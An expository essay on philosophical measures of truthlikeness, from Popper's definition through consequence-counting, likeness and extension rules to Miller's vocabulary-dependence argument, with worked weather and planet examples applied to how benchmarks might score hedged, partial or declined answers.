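After the theorem, Popper was tempted to ignore false consequences and compare only the true ones. He also replied that truthlikeness did not need a precise formal definition, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025).

Comparing only true consequences can rank some false theories, but it favors those that imply more, whether or not the additions are true. Suppose that *A* and *B* are both false and that *A* has all of *B*'s true consequences. Let *f* be a falsehood that *A* implies and *g* any falsehood that *B* implies. "If *f* then *g*" is true because *f* is false, and *B* implies it because *B* implies *g*. *A* therefore implies it too, and since *A* also implies *f*, it implies *g*. So *A* implies everything that *B* implies, including its falsehoods. On this measure, *A* can be closer to the truth than *B* only if it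 is logically stronger, meaning that it also implies something *B* does not.

This leads to the child's play objection, which *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (Cevolani and Festa, 2020) traces to a footnote by Tichý. The objection is that anyone could then improve a false theory by adding an arbitrary claim to it, so a system that had made one mistake could improve its position by making more. In the encyclopedia's example, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". "Cold and dry" would also be closer than "cold", because it adds the true consequence "hot or dry".

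The new definition also fails to rank A, B and C. Each describes the weather completely, so none is logically stronger than another.

Some philosophers, including Miller, have instead measured the distance between two statements by counting the states that only one of them leaves open. A, B and C are then each at a distance of 2 from the truth, because each leaves open one wrong state and rules out the true one. But this measure depends only on how much a statement says and whether it is true, so it puts "there are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" at roughly the same distance from the truth.

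### Counting only relevant consequences

Popper's definition counts the same mistake many times. If "rainy" already counts in A's favour and "cold" against it, "cold and rainy" is not a new error. Schurz and Weingartner (2010) repair the definition in *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem...* by comparing only relevant consequences.

A relevant consequence in their account is a basic claim, such as "rainy" or "dry", or several basic claims joined by "or". An "or" statement does not count if it merely weakens another consequence of the theory. For example, System A implies "cold or still", but only because it implies "cold". The relevant consequences of A, B and C are therefore their basic claims.

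| | True relevant consequences | False relevant consequences |
|---|---|---|
| System A | rainy, windy | cold |
| System B | windy | cold, dry |
| System C | none | cold, dry, still |

A has all of B's true relevant consequences and one more, and it has fewer false ones. The same holds for B compared with C, so A ranks above B and B above C.

Both steps of the Tichý–Miller proof now fail. "Cold and rainy" is not relevant, because it joins two claims with "and". "If it is cold, it is dry" is not relevant either, because it is equivalent to "hot or dry", which has the right form but only weakens B's claim that it is dry.

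The relevant consequences of a theory must together imply the whole theory, or the comparison would ignore part of its content. Burger and Heidema's 1994 definition of relevance does not meet this condition. It allows only statements built with "and" and "or" from basic claims that are all true or all false. "Cold or rainy" and "hot or dry" each combine a true claim with a false one, and neither implies any statement of the permitted kind. The definition therefore cannot distinguish them, although they differ in meaning.

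Schurz and Weingartner's definition keeps such statements and compares them by their relevant consequences. "Hot" implies "hot or rainy", but the two have different relevant consequences, and "hot" ranks higher. The definition also ranks "hot and dry" above "dry", and "dry" above "cold and dry", so adding a claim to a false theory can make it better or worse depending on whether the claim is true.

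### Counting basic features

A simpler repair compares only basic claims. Cevolani, Crupi and Festa (2011), in *Verisimilitude and Belief Change for Conjunctive Theories*, apply it to theories that consist of basic claims joined by "and". One such theory is closer to the truth than another if it makes more true basic claims without more false ones, or fewer false ones without fewer true ones. "More" and "fewer" here refer to set inclusion. This definition has the same structure as Popper's and differs only in the items it compares.

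They draw on a distinction between basic and derived beliefs to explain why other consequences matter less. Someone who believes it is rainy also believes it is rainy or windy, but only because of the first belief. If she stops believing it is rainy, she may lose her reason for believing the second. On this view, derived beliefs are not worth having for their own sake.

This definition ranks A, B and C in the same way as relevant consequences do. It also leaves A and system D (hot, dry and still) unranked, as the earlier partial order did. To rank every pair, Cevolani and colleagues introduce a numerical score:

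score = (true basic claims ÷ *n*) − φ × (false basic claims ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of features and φ is a positive number that determines how much a false claim costs. If φ is 1, a false claim costs as much as a true claim earns.

The table gives the scores of A, B and C for three values of φ. It also includes a system that outputs only "windy" and one that outputs nothing.

| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 3 |
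|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| System B | 0 | −0.33 | −1.67 |
| System C | −0.50 | −1 | −3 |
| "Windy" only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| No claims | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of A, B and C never changes. When a system makes a claim about every feature, its score is 1 − (1 + φ) × (errors ÷ *n*), so more errors always mean a lower score. The method therefore ranks complete answers in the same order as Hamming distance.

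The choice of φ matters when systems can leave questions unanswered. A makes two true claims and one false one, so it ranks above the system that says only "windy" if φ is less than 1 and below it if φ is greater than 1. If φ is greater than 2, A ranks below a system that says nothing. Anyone designing a benchmark that lets systems decline questions has to make the same choice when setting the penalty for a wrong answer. The right value depends on how harmful a false claim is compared with a missing one, and logic does not determine it.

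Cevolani and colleagues report that several other measures, including Schurz and Weingartner's, rank theories of this kind the same way this score does. One exception is the measure that the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto prefers, which conflicts with some of the rankings that their definition gives even without numbers.

With three features, only 27 of the 256 possible statements consist of basic claims joined by "and", including the empty statement, which makes no claims. The method gives poor results for many of the others. "Hot or rainy" is true and fairly informative, while "cold, dry or still" is false and rules out only the true state. Both score 0, the same as the empty statement, because neither implies any basic claim.

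### Counting partial consequences

Cevolani and Festa extend the basic-feature score to such statements. "Hot or rainy" does not imply "hot", but it makes "hot" true in a larger share of the states that remain open. It is hot in four of all eight states, or one half. "Hot or rainy" leaves six states open, and it is hot in four of them, or two thirds. Cevolani and Festa call "hot" a partial consequence of the statement.

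They measure how much information a statement *h* gives about a basic claim *b* as follows:

information = 2 × (share of the states left open by *h* in which *b* is true − 1/2).

The result is 1 if *h* implies *b*, −1 if *h* implies that *b* is false, and 0 if *h* leaves the share at one half. The final score is the total information about true partial consequences minus the total about false ones, with the difference divided by the number of features.

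"Hot or rainy" gives 1/3 of a unit of information about "hot", the same about "rainy", and none about "windy". Its score is (1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 2/9, or about 0.22. "Cold, dry or still" leaves seven states open, and each of its three false claims holds in four of them. It gives 1/7 of a unit of information about each, for a score of −1/7, or about −0.14. The measure now ranks the true statement above the false one.

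A fully implies each of its claims, so its score is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1/3. B scores −1/3 and C scores −1. These equal the basic-feature scores when φ is 1.

Cevolani and Festa also prove that their measure always gives the same ranking as Tichý and Graham Oddie's measure of average likeness to the true state, which seems quite different. That measure takes the share of features on which each open state agrees with the true state and averages these shares. If the average is *v*, the partial-consequence score is 2*v* − 1.

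The two measures agree because they count the same items in a different order. Both can be read from a table with a row for each open state, a column for each feature, and a tick wherever the state matches the truth on that feature. For "hot or rainy", the table has six rows, three columns and 11 ticks. Tichý and Oddie's measure averages along the rows, while Cevolani and Festa's counts down the columns. Both depend on the proportion of cells with ticks, which is 11/18, and 2 × 11/18 − 1 = 2/9.

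### Disputes about weaker statements

The three repairs agree about A, B and C, but they can disagree about statements that leave several states open. "Hot or dry" is true and implies the weaker truth "hot, dry or windy". Popper held that a stronger truth is always closer to the whole truth. Schurz and Weingartner's numerical measure is consistent with this principle, scoring the stronger statement 1/6 and the weaker one 1/9. The partial-consequence measure reverses the order, scoring the stronger statement 0 and the weaker one about 0.05.

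"Hot or dry" gives equal information about the truth "hot" and the falsehood "dry", and these cancel out. Adding "or windy" gives some information about another truth. Cevolani and Festa acknowledge that anyone who considers Popper's principle indispensable will see this result as a flaw in their measure, but they suggest that the principle may hold only for certain kinds of truth. It does hold for their measure when both statements join true basic claims with "and", and when both join them with "or". For example, "hot" scores 1/3 and "hot or rainy" scores 2/9.

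There is a similar dispute about whether weakening a falsehood brings it closer to the truth. Weakening "cold" to "cold or still" raises the partial-consequence score from −1/3 to −2/9, because the weaker statement gives less false information. Schurz and Weingartner also consider the weaker statement closer to the truth, but Niiniluoto disagrees, as Cevolani and Festa report. The most accurate state that each statement allows is wrong about one feature, so the weaker statement is less informative without allowing a more accurate state.

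The ranking of systems that hedge their answers can therefore depend on which repair we choose, even if everyone agrees on the facts and on which features are basic. When every system gives a complete answer, all the repairs give the same ranking.

### Empty truths, infinite theories and richer languages

Popper's definition never ranks a falsehood above a logical truth, because a logical truth has no false consequences. Schurz and Weingartner's comparison of relevant consequences has the same limitation. It gives no ranking between A and "it is rainy or it is not", although A is right about two features and the logical truth gives no information about any of them.

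They reply with a numerical version that adds up weighted relevant consequences, so a theory's true claims can compensate for its false ones. It agrees with their original comparison on every pair the original can rank. The same reply works for the basic-feature score, since A scores 1/3 and a logical truth scores 0 when φ is 1. Whether a particular falsehood beats a logical truth then depends on the weights. B, with one true claim and two false ones, beats it only if φ is less than 1/2, and C never does.

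Adding up weights is straightforward only if a theory has finitely many relevant consequences. Suppose two systems forecast the tide for every future day, and one is wrong every Monday while the other is wrong every Monday and Tuesday. Each makes infinitely many true claims and infinitely many false ones, so subtracting one total from the other gives no definite answer. Comparing the sets still works, because the first system is right whenever the second is, and also on Tuesdays. One could also compare the share of days each gets wrong, 1/7 and 2/7. But a share of an infinite set can change with the order in which one counts its members, and many sets of claims have no natural order like the calendar's.

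Richer languages create further difficulties. "Some planet has rings" does not imply that any particular planet has rings, so it has no basic consequences. The partial-consequence measure can handle the statement if there are only eight planets. Together they have 256 possible combinations of having or lacking rings, and the statement rules out only the one in which none has them. This raises the share of states in which Saturn has rings from 128/256 to 128/255. With infinitely many objects, there are infinitely many states, so the shares can't be found by counting. The encyclopedia mentions a 2007 attempt by Ken Gemes to extend the relevant-consequence approach to richer languages, but it still lists the extension as one of the approach's main difficulties.

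Each repair also needs a list of basic claims. The rankings above use "hot", "rainy" and "windy" as the basic terms. In a language with different basic terms, the same weather could correspond to different claims, and A could have a different number of errors.

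## Measuring how far a wrong answer is from the right one

Counting consequences compares an answer with the truth one statement at a time. In the 1970s, Pavel Tichý and the philosopher Risto Hilpinen independently proposed comparing whole situations instead, such as the weather an answer describes and the actual weather, by how closely they resemble each other. Graham Oddie and Ilkka Niiniluoto later developed this likeness approach. It requires a distance between complete states and an extension rule, which turns those distances into a distance for an answer that leaves several states open.

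### The distance between two states

Hilpinen took the likeness between states as given, but Tichý showed how to calculate it in simple cases by counting the features on which two states agree. The eight states of the weather example can be drawn as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two states that differ on exactly one feature. The Hamming distance between two states is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. If the truth is hot, rainy and windy, three states lie at distance 1, three at distance 2, and one (cold, dry and still) at distance 3.

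Computer scientists use the same distance to model changes of belief. Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999), in *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision*, study systems that learn something that contradicts their beliefs and move to the nearest states that fit the new information. Suppose a system believes that it is hot, rainy and windy, and then learns that it is cold or dry. Under Hamming distance, it now believes that it is either cold, rainy and windy or hot, dry and windy, because each of these states changes only one feature.

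Lehmann and colleagues also mention a trivial distance, which is 0 between identical states and 1 between any two different states. It satisfies every condition for a metric, but it puts systems A, B and C, which make one, two and three errors, equally far from the truth. The likeness approach therefore needs a distance that distinguishes degrees of error. Hamming distance does this, but only after someone has chosen which features to count.

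### Extending the distance to less specific answers

The answer "hot" leaves four states open, at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the truth. Hilpinen compared answers by the nearest and the furthest of their open states. One answer is closer to the truth than another if it is at least as close on both measures and closer on one. "Hot and rainy", with distances 0 and 1, ranks above "hot". The order is only partial, because it does not rank "cold", whose open states lie between 1 and 3, against "cold, dry and windy", whose single state is at 2.

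Three numerical rules rank every pair. If an answer's open states lie at distances *d*₁ to *d*ₙ from the truth, its distance is one of the following:

- min-max average: (smallest *d* + largest *d*) ÷ 2
- average: (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ) ÷ *n*
- min-sum average: (smallest *d* + (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ)) ÷ 2

Niiniluoto proposed the min-max average in 1977 and later the min-sum average. Tichý and Oddie favour the average, which Cevolani and Festa matched by counting partial consequences. The table applies the rules to nine answers.

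| Answer | Distances of open states | Min-max average | Average | Min-sum average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy (true) | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hot (true) | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hot or rainy (true) | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 3.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still (false) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cold, dry and windy (false) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
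| Cold (false) | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Cold and dry (false) | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry and still (false) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints average distances of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but averaging the distances gives 1 and 2. With the corrected averages, "hot, rainy and still" in one of its examples ties with "hot" instead of ranking above it.

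All three rules give a complete answer its Hamming distance, so they agree about A, B and C. The min-max average ignores every state between the two extremes. Suppose one astronomer says there are 8, 9, 10 or 20 planets, and another says 8, 18, 19 or 20. The true number is 8, so both answers have a min-max average of 6. Averaging over all four numbers gives 3.75 for the first answer and 8.25 for the second, because 9 and 10 are closer to 8 than 18 and 19 are.

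The min-sum average includes the sum to measure how little an answer rules out. Each wrong state the answer leaves open adds to the sum, and more distant states add more. The nearest distance measures how close the answer is to being true. It is 0 for every true answer, so the min-sum average ranks true answers by their sums alone, and a stronger truth always ranks above a weaker one that it implies.

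### When another mistake improves the score

Suppose a system has answered "cold and dry", which is wrong on both counts, and now adds "still", which is also wrong. Its distance rises from 2.5 to 3 on the average rule but falls from 3.5 to 3 on the min-sum rule, so the min-sum rule ranks the longer answer closer to the truth. This happens because the sum of the open states' distances falls from 5 to 3, which outweighs the rise in the nearest open state's distance from 2 to 3.

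The min-sum rule also ranks "cold, dry and still" above "cold", with scores of 3 and 4.5 respectively. The encyclopedia says the rule ranks this pair the other way, although its own table contains these figures. A system that has made one mistake can therefore improve its score by making two more. This is a less general version of the child's play objection to counting only true consequences, because adding a mistake does not always help.

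The effect depends on how many other errors the system makes. If a system makes *e* errors and leaves one other feature open, its min-sum distance is 1.5*e* + 0.5. If it makes a wrong claim about that feature instead, its distance is *e* + 1. With no other errors, leaving the feature open is better (0.5 against 1). With one other error the two options tie at 2, and with two or more the wrong claim is better. Under the average rule, an open feature counts as half an error, so leaving it open is always better than getting it wrong.

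This reversal comes partly from adding two quantities with different ranges. In the weather example, the nearest distance is at most 3 and the sum is at most 12. If we give the nearest distance a weight *w* and the sum a weight 1 − *w*, "cold and dry" scores 5 − 3*w* and "cold, dry and still" scores 3. The shorter answer ranks closer whenever *w* is greater than 2/3. Dividing each quantity by its maximum before averaging them amounts to setting *w* to 0.8, so the min-sum rule agrees with the average rule about this pair.

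### A system that declines to answer

If a system gives no description of the weather, we can treat its answer as a tautology, such as "it is rainy or it is not". A tautology is true in all eight possible states. Their distances from the actual state are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 12.

The average rule gives this system a distance of 1.5, which ranks it between a system with one error and a system with two. A system that decided each feature by tossing a coin would also make 1.5 errors on average. The rule therefore treats declining as worth exactly as much as guessing at random, so a system with no information about the weather neither gains nor loses, on average, by guessing. Answering improves a system's average score if it is more likely to be right than wrong about each feature.

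The unweighted min-sum rule gives the system that declines to answer a distance of 6, twice that of the system that is wrong about everything. This makes sense only if leaving a question open is worse than any mistake about it. The penalty also grows very quickly with the number of features. With ten features, declining to answer has an average distance of 5 but a min-sum distance of 2,560, while getting all ten wrong has a distance of 10 under both rules. Few people would want a medical chatbot ranked this way, since a patient who gets no diagnosis can consult someone else, but one who gets a wrong diagnosis may act on it.

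The weights also affect where declining ranks. With three features, declining scores 12 × (1 − *w*), and a complete answer scores its number of errors regardless of the weights. Declining ranks above an answer with three errors if *w* is greater than 3/4, above one with two errors if *w* is greater than 5/6, and above one with a single error if *w* is greater than 11/12. If each quantity is divided by its maximum, declining ranks between answers with two and three errors.

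Popper's definition favours caution the most, since it never ranks a false answer above a tautology, however many truths the answer contains. It seldom ranks the tautology, which amounts to declining to answer, higher either, because most false answers have true consequences that a tautology lacks. Hilpinen's order is similarly limited because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it cannot place Newton's theory closer to the truth than a tautology, although engineers can predict a great deal with the theory and nothing with the tautology. These results are reasonable only if no amount of correct information can make up for a single falsehood.

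None of the rules accounts for why a system abstained or how serious a mistake would have been. A designer who knows how serious mistakes would be can set a penalty for wrong answers that makes abstaining the best choice for an unsure system.

### Whether a stronger truth is always closer

The average rule can rank a true answer below a tautology, which rules out nothing. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. The answer "either all three hold, or at most one does" is true, and it leaves open states at distances 0, 2, 2, 2 and 3 from the truth. Its average distance is 1.8, while a tautology's is 1.5. This breaks Popper's principle that a stronger truth is always closer to the whole truth, since the answer is stronger than a tautology because it rules out three wrong states and keeps the right one.

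The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against the principle with three sequences of answers about the number of planets, which is 8. The first sequence starts with "10 to 20", continues with "11 to 20", and ends with "20". Its answers are all false, and they seem to get further from the truth as they become more specific. The second sequence adds 8 as an alternative to each answer, running from "8, or 10 to 20" to "8 or 20", so its answers are all true. The third adds 9 instead of 8, so its answers are all false, and they too seem to get steadily worse.

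Popper's principle implies that the true sequence gets steadily closer to the truth. The argument against this is that 8 and 9 are so close that it would be odd if adding 8 to each answer made the sequence improve while adding 9 made it deteriorate. The true sequence should therefore deteriorate too, contrary to the principle.

Neither numerical rule fully supports the judgements in this argument. The table gives the distances at the start and end of each sequence and at one point near the end.

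| Answer | Average | Min-sum average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 7.0 | 39.5 |
| 17 to 20 | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 8, or 10 to 20 | 6.4 | 38.5 |
| 8, or 17 to 20 | 8.4 | 21.0 |
| 8 or 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 9, or 10 to 20 | 6.5 | 39.5 |
| 9, or 17 to 20 | 8.6 | 22.0 |
| 9 or 20 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Under the average rule, only the sequence from "10 to 20" to "20" gets worse throughout. The other two get worse at first and then improve, because the number near the truth makes up a growing share of the open possibilities. Under the unweighted min-sum rule, all three sequences improve throughout, so "20" ranks far above "10 to 20". The argument may still count against Popper's principle, but it relies on judgements that neither rule reproduces.

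The two sides also value different things in an answer. Popper's principle suits an inquirer who can keep investigating. Learning that there are 8 or 20 planets leaves them only one wrong number to eliminate instead of eleven, which is real progress. The average suits someone who has to act on the answer as it stands. If they picked one of the two numbers at random, they would be off by 6 on average, which is hardly better than the 6.4 for the longer list.

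Adding correct information to a false answer can increase its distance from the truth. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets, then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7. That leaves only 100, and the distance rises from 46.5 to 92 under the average and min-max rules, and from 47 to 92 under the min-sum rule. A trained model that gains a true belief can therefore move further from its target if its other beliefs are wrong.

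### Whether anything objective selects the rule

Schurz and Weingartner, who favour counting relevant consequences, consider the choice of extension rule the main defect of the likeness approach. Even if everyone accepts the same distance between states, there are many ways to extend it to less specific answers, and they see no objective way to choose among them. Their own numerical measure still involves some choices of this kind, because it requires weights for consequences.

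Supporters of the likeness approach can reply by looking for general principles that only one rule satisfies, although this moves the disagreement from rules to principles. For example, only the average rule satisfies these two conditions: a complete answer's distance is the distance of its one state, and merging two answers with no states in common gives the mean of their distances, weighted by the number of states each leaves open. But anyone who accepts Popper's principle will reject the merging condition, because it lets "hot or dry" move closer to the truth when it is weakened to "hot, dry or windy".

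Philosophers also differ about what should settle such disagreements. Tichý started from judgements about particular cases and rejected principles that conflicted with them. Popper and Miller trusted general principles more than intuitions about cases. Niiniluoto uses principles and judgements about cases to correct each other, so he accepts a rule that gives some odd results about false answers because it also gives a general guarantee about true ones.

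We cannot combine the attractive principles of every approach. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proves that adding the demands of either the content or the consequence approach to a strong form of the likeness approach trivialises truthlikeness, the same defect that ruined Popper's definition. Keeping only the demands about content avoids this but leaves the concept underdetermined. Oddie's result does not determine which plausible principle to give up.

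A benchmark that scores hedged answers, ranges or refusals has adopted an extension rule, whether or not its designers describe it as one.

### Numerical answers and lists of claims

Many answers consist of several numbers in different units, which Hamming distance can only mark right or wrong. Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, scores each number by how far it is from the best available measurement:

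score = 1 − min(1, |claimed value − measured value| ÷ scale).

The scale is an error chosen in advance, in the same units as the claim. Any error that large or larger scores 0. With a scale of 8 planets, the answer 9 scores 0.875, while 20 and 9 billion both score 0. Romero therefore recommends keeping the original errors wherever differences between errors beyond the scale matter.

The score estimates how well a claim fits the facts, but it is only as accurate as the measurement it uses. Suppose a quantity is really 100 but a faulty instrument gives 110. With a scale of 100, the claim "110" scores 1 and the correct claim "100" scores 0.9. Recalibrating the instrument reverses the order. Similarly, with a scale of 3.5, a claim that the star ζ Puppis loses 4.0 millionths of a solar mass per year scores 0.857 against an estimate of 3.5. But that estimate has a stated uncertainty of a factor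 of two. If the true figure were 7.0, the claim would score only 0.14 on the same scale.

For a list of claims, Romero averages the scores. Earlier theories, including his own, combined claims two at a time, which made the result depend on the grouping. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, averaging the first pair and then averaging the result with the third score gives 0.375, while starting with the last pair gives 0.625. Averaging all three at once gives 0.5 in any order. Group averages can still be combined if each is weighted by the size of its group. Three claims that average 0.8 and two that average 0.3 have a joint score of 0.6, whereas the plain average of the two group scores is 0.55. The same discrepancy arises when a benchmark averages its category scores and the categories contain different numbers of questions.

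Adding accurate but irrelevant claims can also raise a list's average score. Suppose a laboratory report gives an electrical resistance as 10 ohms when the measured value is 100, so the claim scores 0.1. Adding nine accurate claims about marks on the specimen holder raises the average to 0.91. Romero weights each claim's score by its relevance to the question and divides the sum by the total weight, so claims with no relevance leave the score at 0.1. But many claims with small positive weights can still outweigh an important error.

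Splitting a claim can also change the score. In another example, a report gives two resistances as 90 and 240 ohms, when the measured values are 100 and 200. The claims score 0.9 and 0.8, for an average of 0.85. "240 ohms" is equivalent to "at least 240 and at most 240". If those bounds count as separate claims, they score 0.8 and 1, and the average rises to 0.9, although the report contains no new information. Romero therefore requires a fixed list of elementary claims before any comparison, but acknowledges that his theory provides no general method for choosing that list.

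Romero's score treats silence differently from all the extension rules. A system that says only "rainy and windy" would score 1, because the average covers only the claims it makes. A system that makes no claims gets no score, and the average leaves out claims that nobody can check instead of counting them as 0. Romero says his score measures accuracy, not distance from the complete truth, and he advises reporting separately how much of the question an answer covers. Without that figure, the score has the same weakness as a benchmark that counts only the questions a system answers.

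### How scales and weights change the order

Romero tests his method by comparing the report above, X, with another report, Y, which puts the two resistances at 98 and 250 ohms. Y is closer on the first resistance and X on the second. The table shows their scores under several assessments. Romero discusses the choice of weights, the penalty and the rule for combining scores used in the last three rows in general terms or with other numbers, and the table applies them to this pair.

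| Assessment | X | Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors relative to the measured values, equal weights | 0.850 | 0.865 | Y |
| Errors relative to an operating range of 200 ohms for each | 0.875 | 0.870 | X |
| As in the first row, but the first resistance is really 95 ohms | 0.875 | 0.860 | X |
| As in the first row, with 30% of the weight on the first resistance | 0.830 | 0.819 | X |
| As in the first row, with relative errors squared | 0.975 | 0.969 | X |
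| As in the first row, using only the lower of the two scores | 0.800 | 0.750 | X |

Y leads in the first row, but its lead depends on how the resistances are weighted and how precisely they are known. Y gains 0.08 on the first resistance and loses 0.05 on the second, so it ranks higher only if the first has more than 5/13 of the weight, or about 38%. If the first resistance is known to within 2 ohms and the second to within 5, Y leads by 0.015 throughout those ranges. If the first is known only to within 5 ohms, we can't tell which system ranks higher.

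Dividing an error by the measured value suits a question about proportional accuracy, while dividing it by the operating range suits a question about how a device will perform. Squaring the errors penalises one large error more heavily than several small ones with the same total. Using only the lowest score makes sense when every part has to work, as in a circuit that fails if either component is badly wrong. An average can hide a failure to meet a strict requirement. If the second resistance had to be within 20 ohms of the true value, both reports would fail despite scoring about 0.85.

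Some comparisons do not depend on these choices. For a single quantity, changing the scale can't reverse the order of two claims, although the cut-off can make them tie. For several quantities, if both reports are assessed in the same way and a larger error never raises the score, a report that is at least as close as another on every quantity never scores lower, whatever the scales and weights. A third report that gave the resistances as 98 and 240 ohms would match Y on the first and X on the second, so neither X nor Y could rank above it in any row of the table.

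## How the ranking depends on the vocabulary

Counting errors requires a list of features to check. David Miller, one of the two philosophers who refuted Popper's definition, argued from 1974 onwards that a different list can describe the same states equally well and reverse the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most powerful and influential argument against the likeness approach.

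### Miller's argument

Suppose some people describe the weather with "hot" and two terms of their own. They call the weather "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and not windy. The table translates the truth and the answers of systems A, B and C into these terms.

| | Usual terms | Errors | New terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
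| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| System A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| System B | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| System C | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Changing the weights does not restore the original order. In the new terms, B repeats C's error about heat and adds another, and A repeats both of B's errors and adds a third, so C ranks highest under any positive weights. The original partial order, from A down to C, depended on the vocabulary even though it needed no weights. Rankings based on counting basic claims or relevant consequences also depend on the vocabulary.

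Miller's argument has four premises:

- A complete answer is closer to the truth if it gets fewer basic features wrong.
- The two descriptions in each row of the table make the same claim.
- The closeness of a claim to the truth does not depend on which words express it.
- Neither set of terms is better than the other for counting errors.

If both sets of terms are suitable for counting errors, A is closer than C on one count and C is closer than A on the other. If the descriptions make the same claims and the wording doesn't matter, these results contradict each other, so at least one premise must be false. Miller rejects the premise that counting features measures closeness to the truth, while his opponents reject one of the others.

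### Why logic does not favour the usual terms

Whether a term is basic or compound depends on the starting vocabulary. In the original vocabulary, "rainy" is basic and "minnesotan" is a compound of heat and rain, but this is not a reason to reject the new terms. Someone who starts with them can define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan". A hot day is minnesotan when it rains, and a cold day is minnesotan when it doesn't, so this definition picks out exactly the rainy days. "Windy" can likewise be defined as "hot if and only if arizonan".

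Combining heat, rain and wind with "if and only if" gives seven features, including the original three and treating a feature and its opposite as one. Twenty-eight sets of three of these features distinguish all eight states, so each can serve as a vocabulary. A is closer to the truth than C in 10 of these vocabularies, C is closer in 10, and they tie in 8.

### A distance that every relabelling leaves unchanged

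There is a distance between states that stays the same in every vocabulary, but it can't distinguish a small error from a large one, so we still have to choose a vocabulary.

Let *d* be a metric on a finite set of states, and suppose that no relabelling of the states changes it. In symbols, for every one-to-one reassignment π of the states,

*d*(π(*x*), π(*y*)) = *d*(*x*, *y*).

For any two different states *x* and *y*, and any two different states *u* and *v*, some relabelling sends *x* to *u* and *y* to *v*, with the remaining states matched in any order. Since relabelling does not change *d*, *d*(*u*, *v*) = *d*(*x*, *y*), so all different states are the same distance apart. Apart from its scale, *d* is the trivial distance that Lehmann and colleagues mention. We can use it to identify a wrong answer, but not to tell whether that answer is nearly right.

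Averaging over vocabularies gives the same result. Across the 28 vocabularies above, every wrong state has an average of 12/7 errors, or about 1.7.

A useful distance must change under some relabellings. Eight states described by three two-valued features can be relabelled in 40,320 ways. Hamming distance stays the same under only 48 of these, which reorder the features, swap the two values of one or more features, or do both. Anyone who uses Hamming distance needs a reason to treat those 48 as harmless and the others as real changes.

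### The ugly duckling theorem

Trying to be neutral by counting every possible feature, instead of choosing a few, also fails, as Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. His ugly duckling theorem assumes that there are finitely many objects, that a property is just the set of objects that have it, that every set of objects counts as a property, and that all properties count equally. Any two different objects then have the same number of properties in common, so a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

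The proof counts the sets that can be formed from *n* objects, of which there are 2ⁿ. To form a set that contains two given objects, we decide whether to include each of the other *n* − 2, which gives 2ⁿ⁻² sets. Another 2ⁿ⁻² sets contain neither object, 2ⁿ⁻² contain only the first, and 2ⁿ⁻² contain only the second. Two different objects agree on a property when its set contains both or neither, so they agree on exactly half of all properties.

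For the eight weather states, each of these four numbers is 64, so A, B and C each have 64 true consequences and 64 false ones. A true consequence of A is a set that contains both A's state and the true state, and a false consequence is a set that contains A's state but not the true state.

If there are infinitely many objects, any two of them share membership in infinitely many sets, so counting shared sets cannot distinguish one pair from another. Quine (1969) considers defining similarity as having more properties in common, but objects that this only replaces the problem of defining similarity with the problem of deciding what counts as a property.

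The theorem no longer applies if some properties count more than others or do not count at all. Nelson Goodman criticised this solution in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He argued that people must select the relevant properties and weigh their importance to judge similarity, and that both the selection and the weights can change quickly with the context. His argument does not assume that the number of objects is finite or that every set is a property. But it would lose its force if, for example, a purpose or a specification fixed the relevant properties and their weights.

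### Whether some features are more natural

One reply to Miller is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" describe real divisions in nature, while "minnesotan" and "arizonan" are artificial, so we should count errors using only the natural terms. The philosopher David Armstrong leaves it to science to discover which terms are natural, so the best guide would be the basic terms of a mature physics.

The main objection is that we may not know which features are natural, and without that knowledge we could not even estimate closeness. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. In the usual terms, A must be closer to the truth than B, because they differ only about rain and A is right about it. In the new terms, they differ only about whether the weather is minnesotan, and a rainy day is minnesotan exactly when it is hot, so B is closer if the day is hot and A is closer if it is cold.

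This objection is weaker if we have evidence about which features are natural, such as which of them have effects. We could then assign probabilities to the vocabularies and average the errors. If the usual terms have probability *p* and the new ones 1 − *p*, A has 3 − 2*p* expected errors and C has 1 + 2*p*. A ranks higher whenever *p* is greater than 1/2, so we can rank the two without being certain which vocabulary is natural.

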